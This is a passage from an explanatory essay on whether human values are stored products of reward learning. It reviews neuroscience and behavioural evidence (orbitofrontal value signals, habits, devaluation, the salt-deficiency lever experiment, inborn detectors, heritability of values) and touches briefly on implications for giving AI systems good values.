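Feedback can also be rare. When innate circuits don't override the learned guess, the guess becomes the actual valence, so the two can't differ. Byrnes thinks a similar loop can maintain a fear of spiders. If the idea of a spider sets off the bodily reaction, the brain has no independent signal that the reaction to garden spiders is unwarranted, and the fear may persist through thousands of harmless encounters.

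The brain may also pause some kinds of learning. Byrnes speculates that it updates its model of other people's feelings only when they are physically present, but keeps using it when they are away. This might explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even if they could get away with it.

These exceptions support Herd's argument better for some values than for others. A person's hatred of heroin can end up far from the reward heroin would bring, because the person never tries it. A friendship produces new experiences every week, so an ordinary critic could keep valuing it for thirty years only if the friendship kept bringing reward, perhaps through innate sympathy for the friend.

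The pull also complicates Herd's hope of giving an AI system good values by raising the critic's estimate of human flourishing. Byrnes made a similar proposal in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. If the system kept updating its desires, reward could weaken or outcompete the desire its developers had put in. If the developers limited the updates, the system would have to apply a vague concept of flourishing to unfamiliar situations, without the social instincts people rely on when unsure.

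### Value signals in the brain

Herd describes the brain's division between actor and critic as well established. He places the actor in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, and the critic mainly in the amygdala and related areas. In 2004 O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people's brains during a reward-learning task to look for this division. The ventral (lower) striatum behaved more like a critic, and the dorsal (upper) striatum more like an actor. This fits the idea of two systems, but scans can't show which one causes a choice.

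The best-known candidates for neurons that encode value are in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the cortex just above the eyes. In 2006 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported recordings from this area in monkeys choosing between different juices in varying amounts. The choices show how much the monkey values each juice. If it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three of apple, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells that this line of research has found. One tracks the value of a juice on offer, another which juice the monkey chooses, and a third the value of the chosen juice.

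These signals can change with an animal's needs. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reports that the orbitofrontal response to an odour that signals a juice weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that in people, some of the same brain regions track the value of money, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes. One area tracks how people trade money against seeing attractive faces. Herd's critic would need a common scale like this to compare freedom with lunch.

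Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) argues that the brain doesn't normally choose by placing options on a common scale of value. They accept that it can compute values when it needs to, but think simpler methods can explain most choices. For example, a thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person with somewhere to go can choose the car, without carefully valuing either.

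They also point out that people can consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No fixed set of values can produce this pattern, because A would have to be worth more than itself, but a simple rule can. For example, a shopper might buy the better of two tins of tuna unless it costs over 30 pence more, in which case she buys the cheaper one.

| Tin | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1.00 | Low |
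| B | £1.20 | Medium |
| C | £1.40 | High |

She chooses B over A and C over B, since each costs only 20 pence more. But C costs 40 pence more than A, so she chooses A over C.

Hayden and Niv note that a neural signal that rises with value may instead reflect attention, a planned movement or the vigour of an action. They propose that animals often learn policies directly rather than learning values first.

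They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item, which corresponds to r in the earlier equations, while Herd's critic estimates V, so their argument doesn't quite target the critic. Their doubts still affect it indirectly, because adding up different kinds of reward seems to require a common scale.

Researchers have tried to answer this question by interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex, but their results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that the values encoded there help to cause choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*) argue that the region plays a similar role. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from silencing the region's middle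 part. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021, *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*) also point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also carry value signals, so the conflict might arise because they compensate when researchers silence one. The critic could also have a different role from the one Herd gives it. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that orbitofrontal value signals in rats train later behaviour but don't drive the current choice. If the same is true of people, the commenter was closer to the truth about heroin than Herd, at least for this part of the brain.

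### Habits without values

In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that animals also form habits through repetition alone. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action. In a simple version, the strength H of a habit lies between 0 and 1, and each repetition changes it by

H ← H + α(1 − H)

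This rule contains no reward. Suppose a mouse has learned to turn left at a tone, and both its value estimate and its habit strength have reached 0.875. The reward then stops, but the mouse keeps turning left. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value estimate falls and the habit strength rises.

| Unrewarded turns | Value estimate | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.938 |
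| 2 | 0.219 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.984 |

Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal in mice that behaves like an action prediction error. The mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and had to go to a port on one side if most were low, or on the other side if most were high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of the structure, rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

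The response shrank over training, as the turns became more predictable. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same turn grew again. It did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than expected, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum did.

The team then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with the stimulation. But they neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it, so the stimulation seems to have strengthened the response without making anything more attractive.

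A learner can't discover what works by repetition alone, though. In the team's computer model, a learner with only the habit system never learned the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner with only the system driven by reward prediction errors did learn it, and one with both systems learned faster. As the model's reward-trained actor weakened, the habit system took over. The mice showed a similar change. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but had a growing effect once the mice chose correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

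Such habits can last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that in the corresponding part of the primate brain, learned responses last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. Habits are therefore one way for behaviour to persist after reward stops, when a critic would lower its value estimates.

But loving a person is very different from turning left at a sound. If the grandmother moves across town, the girl's habit of walking down the hall to the kitchen is no longer useful. Whatever makes her work out a new bus route has to involve her grandmother, not just a familiar set of movements.

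Shard theory can account for this because its shards influence plans as well as movements. However, a shard that favours any plan involving her grandmother is hard to distinguish from a positive valence on the thought of her. They may differ mainly in how later experience changes them. A critic's estimate moves towards the reward the visits bring, while a tendency that strengthens with use could survive a long run of disappointing visits.

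### If choice used no stored values

If Hayden and Niv are right that people rarely consult a stored scale of value, Herd's thesis would fail as a general account of human preferences. The storage claim could still be true, because policies and habits are also learned structure that guides choice. The origin claim would need some adjustment, since values would come partly from repetition, though in Greenstreet's model reward first has to give the animal an action worth repeating.

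The storage claim would be harder to defend if people construct their preferences as they choose. Hayden and Niv cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed this because different ways of measuring a preference give different answers. On their account, the brain would store memories and rules of thumb, but it would often hold no preference between two options until the person had to choose. The storage claim would then be true of those memories and rules but often not of preferences, and it might be impossible to say which of two conflicting answers was the person's real preference.

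A brain could also have a good critic and not use it for a particular choice. In Greenstreet's model, a well-trained animal's critic still predicts reward, but the habit system selects the action. Lowering the critic's estimate would therefore not change the animal's next turn, and reading only the critic would reveal what the animal expects but not what it will do.

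## Can an animal want something that reward never taught it to want?

If a want is a stored record of past reward, only new experience should change it, whether the brain keeps the record in a critic or an actor. A rat that has always got food by pressing a lever should keep pressing until pressing brings a worse result, and a rat that has always hated a cue should keep hating it until the cue leads to something good. Psychologists have tested both predictions by changing what an outcome is worth to the animal, then watching how it responds to the old lever or cue before the animal can learn anything new from either.

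### Pressing for spoiled food

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food less appealing, either by making the rat sick after it eats the food or by letting it eat until it is full. Then they give the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If it did, the rat could learn from eating the food that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and the researchers couldn't tell what it had wanted beforehand.

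Moderately trained rats press less right away. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models this result with the food worth 1 before the poisoning and −1 afterwards. A rat that stored only a value for the action would still value pressing at about 1, because pressing has never made it sick. To press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. This is model-based choice, as when the girl changes her plans after hearing that her grandmother has sold the house.

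The effect can disappear with long training. Adams found that overtrained rats keep pressing for the spoiled food, and many later studies replicated this. The usual explanation is that looking ahead is accurate but slow, so a well-practised rat relies on the stored value of pressing, which the poisoning hasn't changed, though a habit that stores no value would also keep it pressing. The effect can disappear quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats pressed a lever that slid into the cage at the start of each trial. After one session they pressed less for a food they had just filled up on, but they soon lost this sensitivity with further training.

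Overtraining doesn't always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after at least 100 sessions, rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just been drinking it, though individual rats varied. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another possible explanation for persistence, which is that an overtrained animal may still look ahead but picture the outcome only vaguely. If it expects "something tasty" and not the particular pellet that made it sick, it will keep working.

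Devaluation therefore rules out the simplest version of the thesis, in which every action has one stored value and nothing else affects choice. But both groups of rats still learned what to want or reject from experience, including new experience with the food. One group got sick from it, and the other ate it until it lost its appeal.

### Tasting the food in a new state

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that a change of need often isn't enough to change what a rat works for. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment by Balleine in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for protein pellets or a carbohydrate drink, both new to them. He later made some of the rats hungry and tested them when pressing no longer produced food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already had one of these foods while hungry adjusted their pressing to its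 new value.

This is *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a new state by consuming it in that state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned two actions, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution. When the researchers made them thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Rats that learn to press a lever while hungry also don't immediately press less once they are well fed.

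These results are close to what the thesis predicts. Hunger alone doesn't make the lever more attractive. The rat first has to learn from reward what food is worth when it is hungry. Similarly, a child who has only ever eaten soup on warm days might not think of it on her first freezing walk home.

*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice and links the updating of value to the orbitofrontal cortex. This fits the earlier finding that value signals there affect a rat's later behaviour, through learning, more than its current choice.

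A less favourable reading comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan, who proposed in 2005 that the rat may already be able to predict that food is worth more when it is hungry, but with little confidence because the state is new. It then follows its old habit until tasting the food removes the uncertainty. If they are right, tasting the food makes an existing prediction reliable enough to act on, rather than creating the want.

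### The lever that meant salt

The strongest challenge to the thesis comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They ran a small tube into each rat's mouth so they could deliver a taste whether or not the rat wanted it. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat got a squirt of salt water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing.

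Touching the levers did not affect what the rats got, so this was *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome. In *instrumental* learning, an animal learns that its own action brings the outcome, as when it presses a lever to get food.

After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt.

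Once they were salt-deficient, the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the deficiency hadn't simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

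The rats didn't taste the strong salt again until later that day, when they responded with the tongue movements and paw licks that rats make to pleasant tastes, about 40 times as often as on any earlier day. But tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. Five days after the test, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted salt that strong since the test day.

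So the lever's appeal rose before the rats had ever found salt pleasant, and fell before they had found it unpleasant again. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have learned from the sugar lever that a metal lever can be attractive. That could explain why they nibbled the salt lever instead of, say, searching the floor, but not why they chose it over the lever that predicted nothing.

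To find the brain areas involved, the team measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active, in another 21 rats. Compared with rats in a normal state, rats that saw the salt lever while deficient had 1,700 per cent more Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens and over 450 per cent more in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are. Deficiency without the lever did not significantly raise Fos in the ventral tegmental area, so the circuit seems to respond to the combination of cue and need.

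The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, and an apparent rise in the orbitofrontal cortex wasn't statistically significant. Fos also doesn't show how much dopamine the neurons released. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides more direct evidence about the taste itself. When rats with normal sodium tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen for sugar.

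### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains such results by separating two processes that usually occur together. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, he and Robinson use "liking" for the pleasure of consuming a reward and "wanting" for the pull that a reward or its cue exerts. The quotation marks distinguish this pull from a considered wish to have something. "Wanting" depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile ones and doesn't need dopamine.

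The separation between "wanting" and "liking" matters most in addiction. Berridge and Robinson think that drugs can make the "wanting" system excessively responsive, so that a cue produces a strong craving even if the drug gives little pleasure. This would explain why an ex-smoker might crave a cigarette that he knows he won't enjoy. The salt experiment shows that "wanting" and "liking" reactions to a cue can both change before any new reward. It doesn't demonstrate the separation, since over 80 per cent of the rats also showed "liking" reactions to the lever.

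Berridge concludes that the brain works out how much an animal wants something when the cue appears, based on its present state and what it has learned about the cue, rather than looking up a stored value. On this view, the state needn't be a natural need. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also considers amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine and can change how strongly a rat wants sugar when it meets a sugar cue. If Berridge is right, how much a dopamine burst increases wanting depends on both the cue's learned value and how responsive the dopamine system is at that moment, so a drug could strengthen a desire without teaching the animal anything.

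The model gives this a simple form. If the outcome follows the cue directly and nothing else is due later, one version is:

"wanting" = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value and κ (kappa) represents the animal's present state. When that state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and "wanting" equals r. Suppose r is −1 for the salt lever. If salt deficiency raises κ to about 7.4, log κ is 2 and "wanting" becomes −1 + 2 = +1.

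But this describes the change without explaining it, as Dayan and Berridge acknowledge. The brain also has to apply κ to the right cue. If it added 2 to every cue, the rats would have rushed to the lever that predicted nothing. To single out the salt lever, the brain must have stored that the lever went with *salt*, not just with something bad.

### Can a learner trained by reward explain the result?

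A defender of the thesis can point out that the same outcome doesn't always produce the same reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the reduction of a bodily need. The need, or *drive*, is the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. In the simplest case, with sodium as the only variable:

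drive = |ideal level − present level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 3. For a rat already at 10, the squirt raises the drive from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. For a rat at 4, the same squirt lowers the drive from 6 to 3, so the reward is +3. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, if an animal discounts the future, the behaviour that earns the most reward is the behaviour that keeps its body closest to the ideal state.

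This explains why deficient rats enjoy the salt, and it fits the recordings from dopamine neurons, but it doesn't yet explain why the rats approached the lever before tasting any salt while deficient. An ordinary value estimate for the lever would still be −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and salt now worth +1, the first taste would raise the estimate to 0 and the second to 0.5, so the rat would need two squirts before it found the lever attractive. Keramati and Gutkin's learner can store different values for different bodily states, but these rats had never been deficient before, so they had no values stored for that state.

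Dayan and Berridge propose that the lever makes the rat's brain represent the salty taste and then evaluate it according to the rat's current state. They call this model-based, but ordinary model-based learning isn't enough, because the rat's only memories of that taste are unpleasant. The judgement that salt is good for a body short of sodium has to be inborn. This evaluation probably happens at least partly outside the cortex. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex could still revalue what they had learned when they needed salt.

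This doesn't explain why Balleine's hungry rats had to taste the food before they worked harder for it. Robinson and Berridge think the difference is that their own rats had a distinctive cue in front of them. Dayan and Berridge add that predicting what follows a cue may involve less uncertainty than also predicting what an action will bring. Some independent evidence suggests that reactions to cues follow different rules from actions. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, rats that tended to approach a lever signaling food became more sensitive to devaluation with long training, the reverse of Adams's result. But the difference between cues and actions isn't clear-cut, since sodium-deficient rats in some older experiments pressed more on a lever that had been specifically paired with salt.

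Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a simpler mechanism. In their model, the brain doesn't store one value per cue. It learns a separate value for each kind of reward, using a separate prediction error for each, and adds them up according to present need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each V is the amount of one kind of reward that the cue predicts, and its weight m is how much the animal currently needs that reward. Suppose the rewards are food and salt. The weight on food stays at 1, while the weight on salt rises from −1 to +1 when the rat becomes short of salt.

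| Lever | Food predicted | Salt predicted | Value in the normal state | Value when deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0 | 1 | (1 × 0) + (−1 × 1) = −1 | (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = +1 |
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 1 | (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the salt lever's value changes, as in the experiment, and the learned predictions stay the same throughout. When the rat recovers, the weight and the lever's value both return to −1. The brain only needs to have tracked salt separately from food. It doesn't need to imagine salt or plan anything.

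The model assumes that the brain has a built-in salt count. It also predicts that different dopamine neurons should favour different kinds of reward. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw cues for juice and banana. In 7 of 19 neurons, the response depended on which kind of reward was coming as well as on how much the monkey valued it. They call this result preliminary because it comes from one animal. They also reproduce a finding from rats that had filled up on one of two rewards. The lever for that reward triggered less dopamine on the first trial, before the rats had received any of the reward from it.

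Separate counts can't explain every case. If a rat eats pellets of two flavours, gets sick from one and then avoids only that flavour, a single count for food can't explain the difference, because both flavours add to it. In such cases, the brain must store something closer to the outcome's identity, as Dayan and Berridge propose.

### What is left of the storage claim?

The salt rats had to learn what the lever predicted, or they would have had no reason to choose it. But this learning wasn't enough to make them want it. They first approached the lever before any salt had arrived, so no reward signal directed that approach. The deciding factor was an inborn response to the body's condition. The storage claim should therefore be amended to say that the brain stores what a cue leads to, and present need affects how much the animal wants it.

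This result fits some versions of the thesis better than others. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits already combine learned predictions according to hunger and other needs, so he can accept the result with almost no changes. Herd would have to give his critic information about the body, or have it make several estimates instead of one. The result is harder to explain with a purely trained tendency to act, because past squirts of salt had trained the rats to avoid the lever. Shard theory lets context change which tendencies are active, but no reward had ever linked sodium deficiency to approaching that lever. Pope and Turner could add inborn circuits that act on learned predictions at the moment of choice, but their account would then depend less on what reward has strengthened.

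An animal's needs during learning also affect the values it stores. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish preferred a cue they had first encountered while hungry to an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. A stored value can therefore reflect a need the animal no longer has.

People's appetites work in a similar way. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes how people who eat one food until they are full rate its pleasantness as zero and won't work for more of it, though they usually still want other foods. This is less striking than the salt result because everyone has been full before and could have learned that eating a food until full makes it less pleasant.

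It is less clear that need changes values that serve no bodily purpose. Company may be an intermediate case, since researchers generally assume that animals seek social contact more when they have gone without it. The girl who moved abroad may long for her grandmother more in a lonely month than in a busy one, even with no visit in between, but she would probably say she loves her just as much in both. If so, her love is closer to the lasting, learned part of the want than to the longing she feels on a given day.

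Nobody has shown that the brain defends a particular level of honesty or freedom as it does with sodium. Bodily needs can compete with such values. A starving man may betray a friend for bread, but that could be because hunger made him value bread more while his loyalty stayed the same. A human equivalent of the salt experiment would need a new bodily state that made someone stop caring about loyalty itself before he had experienced any consequences of betrayal.

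## How much of what people value is set by the genome?

The salt-deficient rats approached a lever because they had learned that it meant salt and because their brains had an inborn response to salt when sodium ran low. Genes can build in a response to salt fairly easily because every rat has taste receptors for it. There are no receptors for death, justice or a friend's loyalty. If genes can still make people care about these things directly, the origin claim, that values come mainly from reward-driven learning, is wrong about some of the values that matter most to people.

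### The inaccessibility argument

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes can't do this. He compares evolution to a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the developer has no idea which part of the network will come to represent trees, so she can't write a program in advance that finds the "tree" concept and rewards it. Turner thinks genes are in the same position with a child's brain. His argument has four steps:

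1. People learn abstract concepts such as death during their lives, and nobody could predict which neurons will represent them.
2. Genes can only connect an inborn circuit to neurons in predictable places.
3. So genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.
4. So genes have to shape values indirectly, through simple detectors attached to the senses, the reward those detectors trigger, and the general settings of the learning process.

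By the same reasoning, Turner rules out inborn detectors for thinking about one's family, cheating on a partner or noticing that someone has higher status. He has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the argument would also rule out things that genes do. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that genes build spines and hearts without having to "scan" a finished one. Pope replied that he and Turner were describing a limit on how an inborn circuit can connect to something learned. That seems right, because genes build the spine themselves, whereas a child learns the concept of death from conversations and the deaths of pets.

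Turner doesn't treat the argument as a proof. In 2022 he lowered his estimate of the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought from 8 per cent to 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent, because researchers had invented *gradient routing*, a way of training a network so that particular data changes only particular parts of it. If genes can steer learning like this, they could influence roughly where a concept forms.

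### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The human genome is too small to hold a separate instruction for every connection in the cortex. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can hold 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. A full list of the cortex's connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, over 150,000 times as much. But a short program can produce far more data than it contains, as a commenter on Miller's essay pointed out. Genes could hold a rule such as "connect cells of this type to nearby cells of that type".

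Dániel Barabási, a neuroscientist at Harvard, thinks such rules could determine a great deal. In PsyPost's *Harvard scientists just revealed a remarkable fact about brain development*, he says that by his team's calculations, development contains enough information to specify every connection, even in the human brain. To see whether a complex behaviour could emerge without learning, his team raised zebrafish larvae in a drug that silenced their neurons. IFLScience's *Brain wiring for fundamental behaviors may be written in the genome* explains that the larvae survived because they can breathe through their skin and feed on their yolk. The researchers then washed out the drug and showed the fish a moving pattern, which zebrafish normally turn to follow. The fish followed it correctly 75 to 90 per cent of the time, although their brains had been unable to learn from neural activity while they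 developed.

The experiment shows that genes can build a working visual reflex, but Turner already accepts inborn circuits of this kind. A zebrafish larva also has no cortex like a mammal's.

Ferrets are a better test because their visual wiring at birth is at the stage other mammals reach in the womb. According to Duke Health, Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz examined newborn ferrets for a pattern of stripes that is part of the visual cortex's basic adult wiring. Their results challenged the view that the cortex needs early visual stimulation to form this pattern. A proposal described by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology goes further. Its proponents think that genes hardwire most circuits, that rapid learning is infrequent but powerful, and that most of the brain's continual changes only refine the existing wiring. They suggest that people overestimate learning partly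 because human infants finish developing after birth.

Shard theory already allows for genes to set the brain's broad layout, and Byrnes thinks this layout biases particular regions towards learning particular kinds of pattern. Designers do something similar when they decide how the layers of an artificial network connect before training it from random weights. He thinks the ferret's stripes are part of the layout, and that the animal still has to learn what it sees.

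Turner's argument only requires the neurons for abstract concepts to be unpredictable, which is much easier to believe than that the whole cortex starts out random. Byrnes points out that young children have no concept of death, and that some cultures might have two. Even if everyone's concept of death ended up within the same millimetre of cortex, it would probably involve different neurons in each person.

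Turner, who like Pope draws on evidence from blind people, argues that if caring about others depended on a circuit that checked one location in the brain, people blind from birth should have lost it, because their brains are organised very differently, yet they still care about others. Turner is responding to the suggestion that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same place relative to, say, the areas that recognise shapes.

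### How an inborn detector can reach an abstract thought

Byrnes accepts that genes can't specify in advance where in the brain a concept will be, but he thinks they can build a system that finds it. He described how in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and a revised preprint with the same title (2026) keeps the basic design. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes specify in detail.

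The steering part has its own senses. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes one of them, the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that is separate from the visual cortex and can drive behaviour quickly. In 2013 Yilmaz and Meister showed mice a dark disc growing overhead, like something swooping down. The mice either started running for shelter within a second or froze.

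Such detectors are crude. Byrnes's example is an inborn detector for skittering spiders, which would also respond to a centipede and would miss a dangerous spider that was sitting still. It can't respond to the words "there's a spider behind you". His explanation of why people react to those words goes like this:

1. A spider skitters past, and the detector sets off a jolt of arousal.
2. It also pulls attention to the spider, pushing out whatever the person was daydreaming about.
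3. A learned predictor, one of what he elsewhere calls thought assessors, receives signals from the cortex and learns which of them go with the jolt. Because of the shift in attention, these are signals about spiders and not about the daydream.
4. Later, someone mentions a spider. The concept becomes active in the cortex, the predictor responds, and its output sets off the inborn reaction even though the detector has seen nothing.

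Suppose the full reaction has a strength of 1 and the predictor closes half of its error each time. After two spiders, the concept alone produces a reaction of 0.75. If the predictor also learned from every warning with no spider in sight, five warnings would reduce this to about 0.02. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the predictor updates only while the person is paying attention to what they see. He suggests the same kind of pause in learning for feelings about absent friends.

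This weakens the second step of the inaccessibility argument. Even if genes can only connect circuits to predictable places, they can single out a concept without specifying its location. They can build a detector, a predictor with broad access to the cortex, and a rule that trains the predictor on the detector's output. Whatever concept is active when the detector fires will then come to trigger the reaction.

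A commenter on Turner's essay describes imprinting, the process that attaches a gosling to its mother, in similar terms. The inborn circuit only has to pick her out roughly, and a much more detailed learned picture of her then takes over.

A narrower version of Turner's conclusion still holds. The method only works for concepts that reliably occur together with something an inborn circuit can detect. It works for spiders and mothers. Death is harder because it doesn't look or sound like any one thing, and Byrnes doubts that people have an inborn fear of it.

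### From a face to a principle

Caring about other people is a much more important case. Byrnes's theory of it can be followed through the girl and her grandmother.

Soon after birth, inborn detectors in a baby's brainstem respond to faces, voices and touch. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. A predictor learns to switch it on too, so before long just thinking of her grandmother activates the signal.

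Meanwhile, another predictor learns to link the girl's conscious feelings to her bodily states, such as the feeling of pain to the bodily state of pain. Byrnes proposes that when her grandmother winces on the stairs, the "conspecific" signal briefly cuts off the girl's attention to her own body, so any feeling represented in her cortex at that moment is most likely her grandmother's. The predictor responds to that feeling as pain. The steering part then receives "person" and "pain" together, and it can react to the combination without identifying the grandmother.

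Its reaction depends on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pain produces negative reward, while an enemy's produces positive reward. So the girl feels bad, fetches a cushion, and feels better when her grandmother does. Ordinary reward learning can build on that. At thirty, she may hear someone say that no old person should be left in pain, and find the thought appealing. In Byrnes's view, moral reasoning largely consists of noticing which thoughts appeal to us, and this one appeals to her partly because of the old reaction to a friend's pain.

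In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person isn't thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: I want them to like and admire me | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer |

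*Social drives 2* (2025) is about approval reward, which Byrnes uses to explain why people follow norms. The drive doesn't favour any particular norm, so whether a teenager wants to be ruthless or honest depends on which trait their friends admire.

This theory changes what "reward" means in the thesis. Byrnes points out that people can receive reward just by thinking, such as when they realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The inborn circuit delivers the reward, but only because learned predictors have recognised the compliment. So some of the reward that trains people's values depends on what they have learned.

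Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but he calls the social circuit speculative, and nobody has found the neurons that would represent "friend" and "enemy". Some animal evidence is compatible with the circuit. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats would free a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. But Byrnes says a simpler mechanism could explain this kind of helping, such as an inborn reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks.

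Beren Millidge thinks that people may need less inborn machinery than this. He argues that learned estimates of reward generalise, so a brain that has learned that its own pain is bad will tend to respond to other people's pain in the same way. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, because brains easily learn different reactions to similar things, such as tofu and feta. Someone else's broken leg doesn't hurt the observer, so if the observer's reaction were only an overgeneralisation, ordinary learning should remove it. This objection makes an inborn source of sympathy more likely, though not necessarily the one Byrnes describes.

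### What the heritability of values shows

Miller's main objection to shard theory comes from *behaviour genetics*, which studies how far genetic differences explain differences between people. He describes shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" view and in response lists many heritable values, including moral, religious and consumer preferences. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. A 2015 analysis of twin studies found an average heritability of 49 per cent across 17,804 traits, most of them behavioural.

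The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In its simplest form:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose the correlation for some political attitude is 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 0.4. Growing up in the same family accounts for another 0.2, and experiences the twins don't share, together with measurement error, account for the remaining 0.4. The formula assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that affect their politics, and that couples don't choose each other for their politics. Couples often do, which makes fraternal twins more alike and the estimate too low.

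In 2014, Hatemi and colleagues pooled data on over 12,000 pairs of twins from five countries and found a genetic influence on political ideology with almost every measure they used. But when they searched the genome for the variants responsible, no single variant reached statistical significance, presumably because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. Researchers who estimate heritability from measured DNA tend to get lower figures than twin studies, partly because their methods miss rare variants.

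A heritability of 40 per cent for political views means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in those views in one population at one time, not that genes determine 40 per cent of a person's politics. Genes build people's arms, but the heritability of having two arms is close to zero, because most people who have fewer lost one in an accident. Similarly, love for one's children could be entirely inborn yet show almost no heritability if nearly everyone had it. Conversely, party preferences can be heritable even though no gene contains information about parties.

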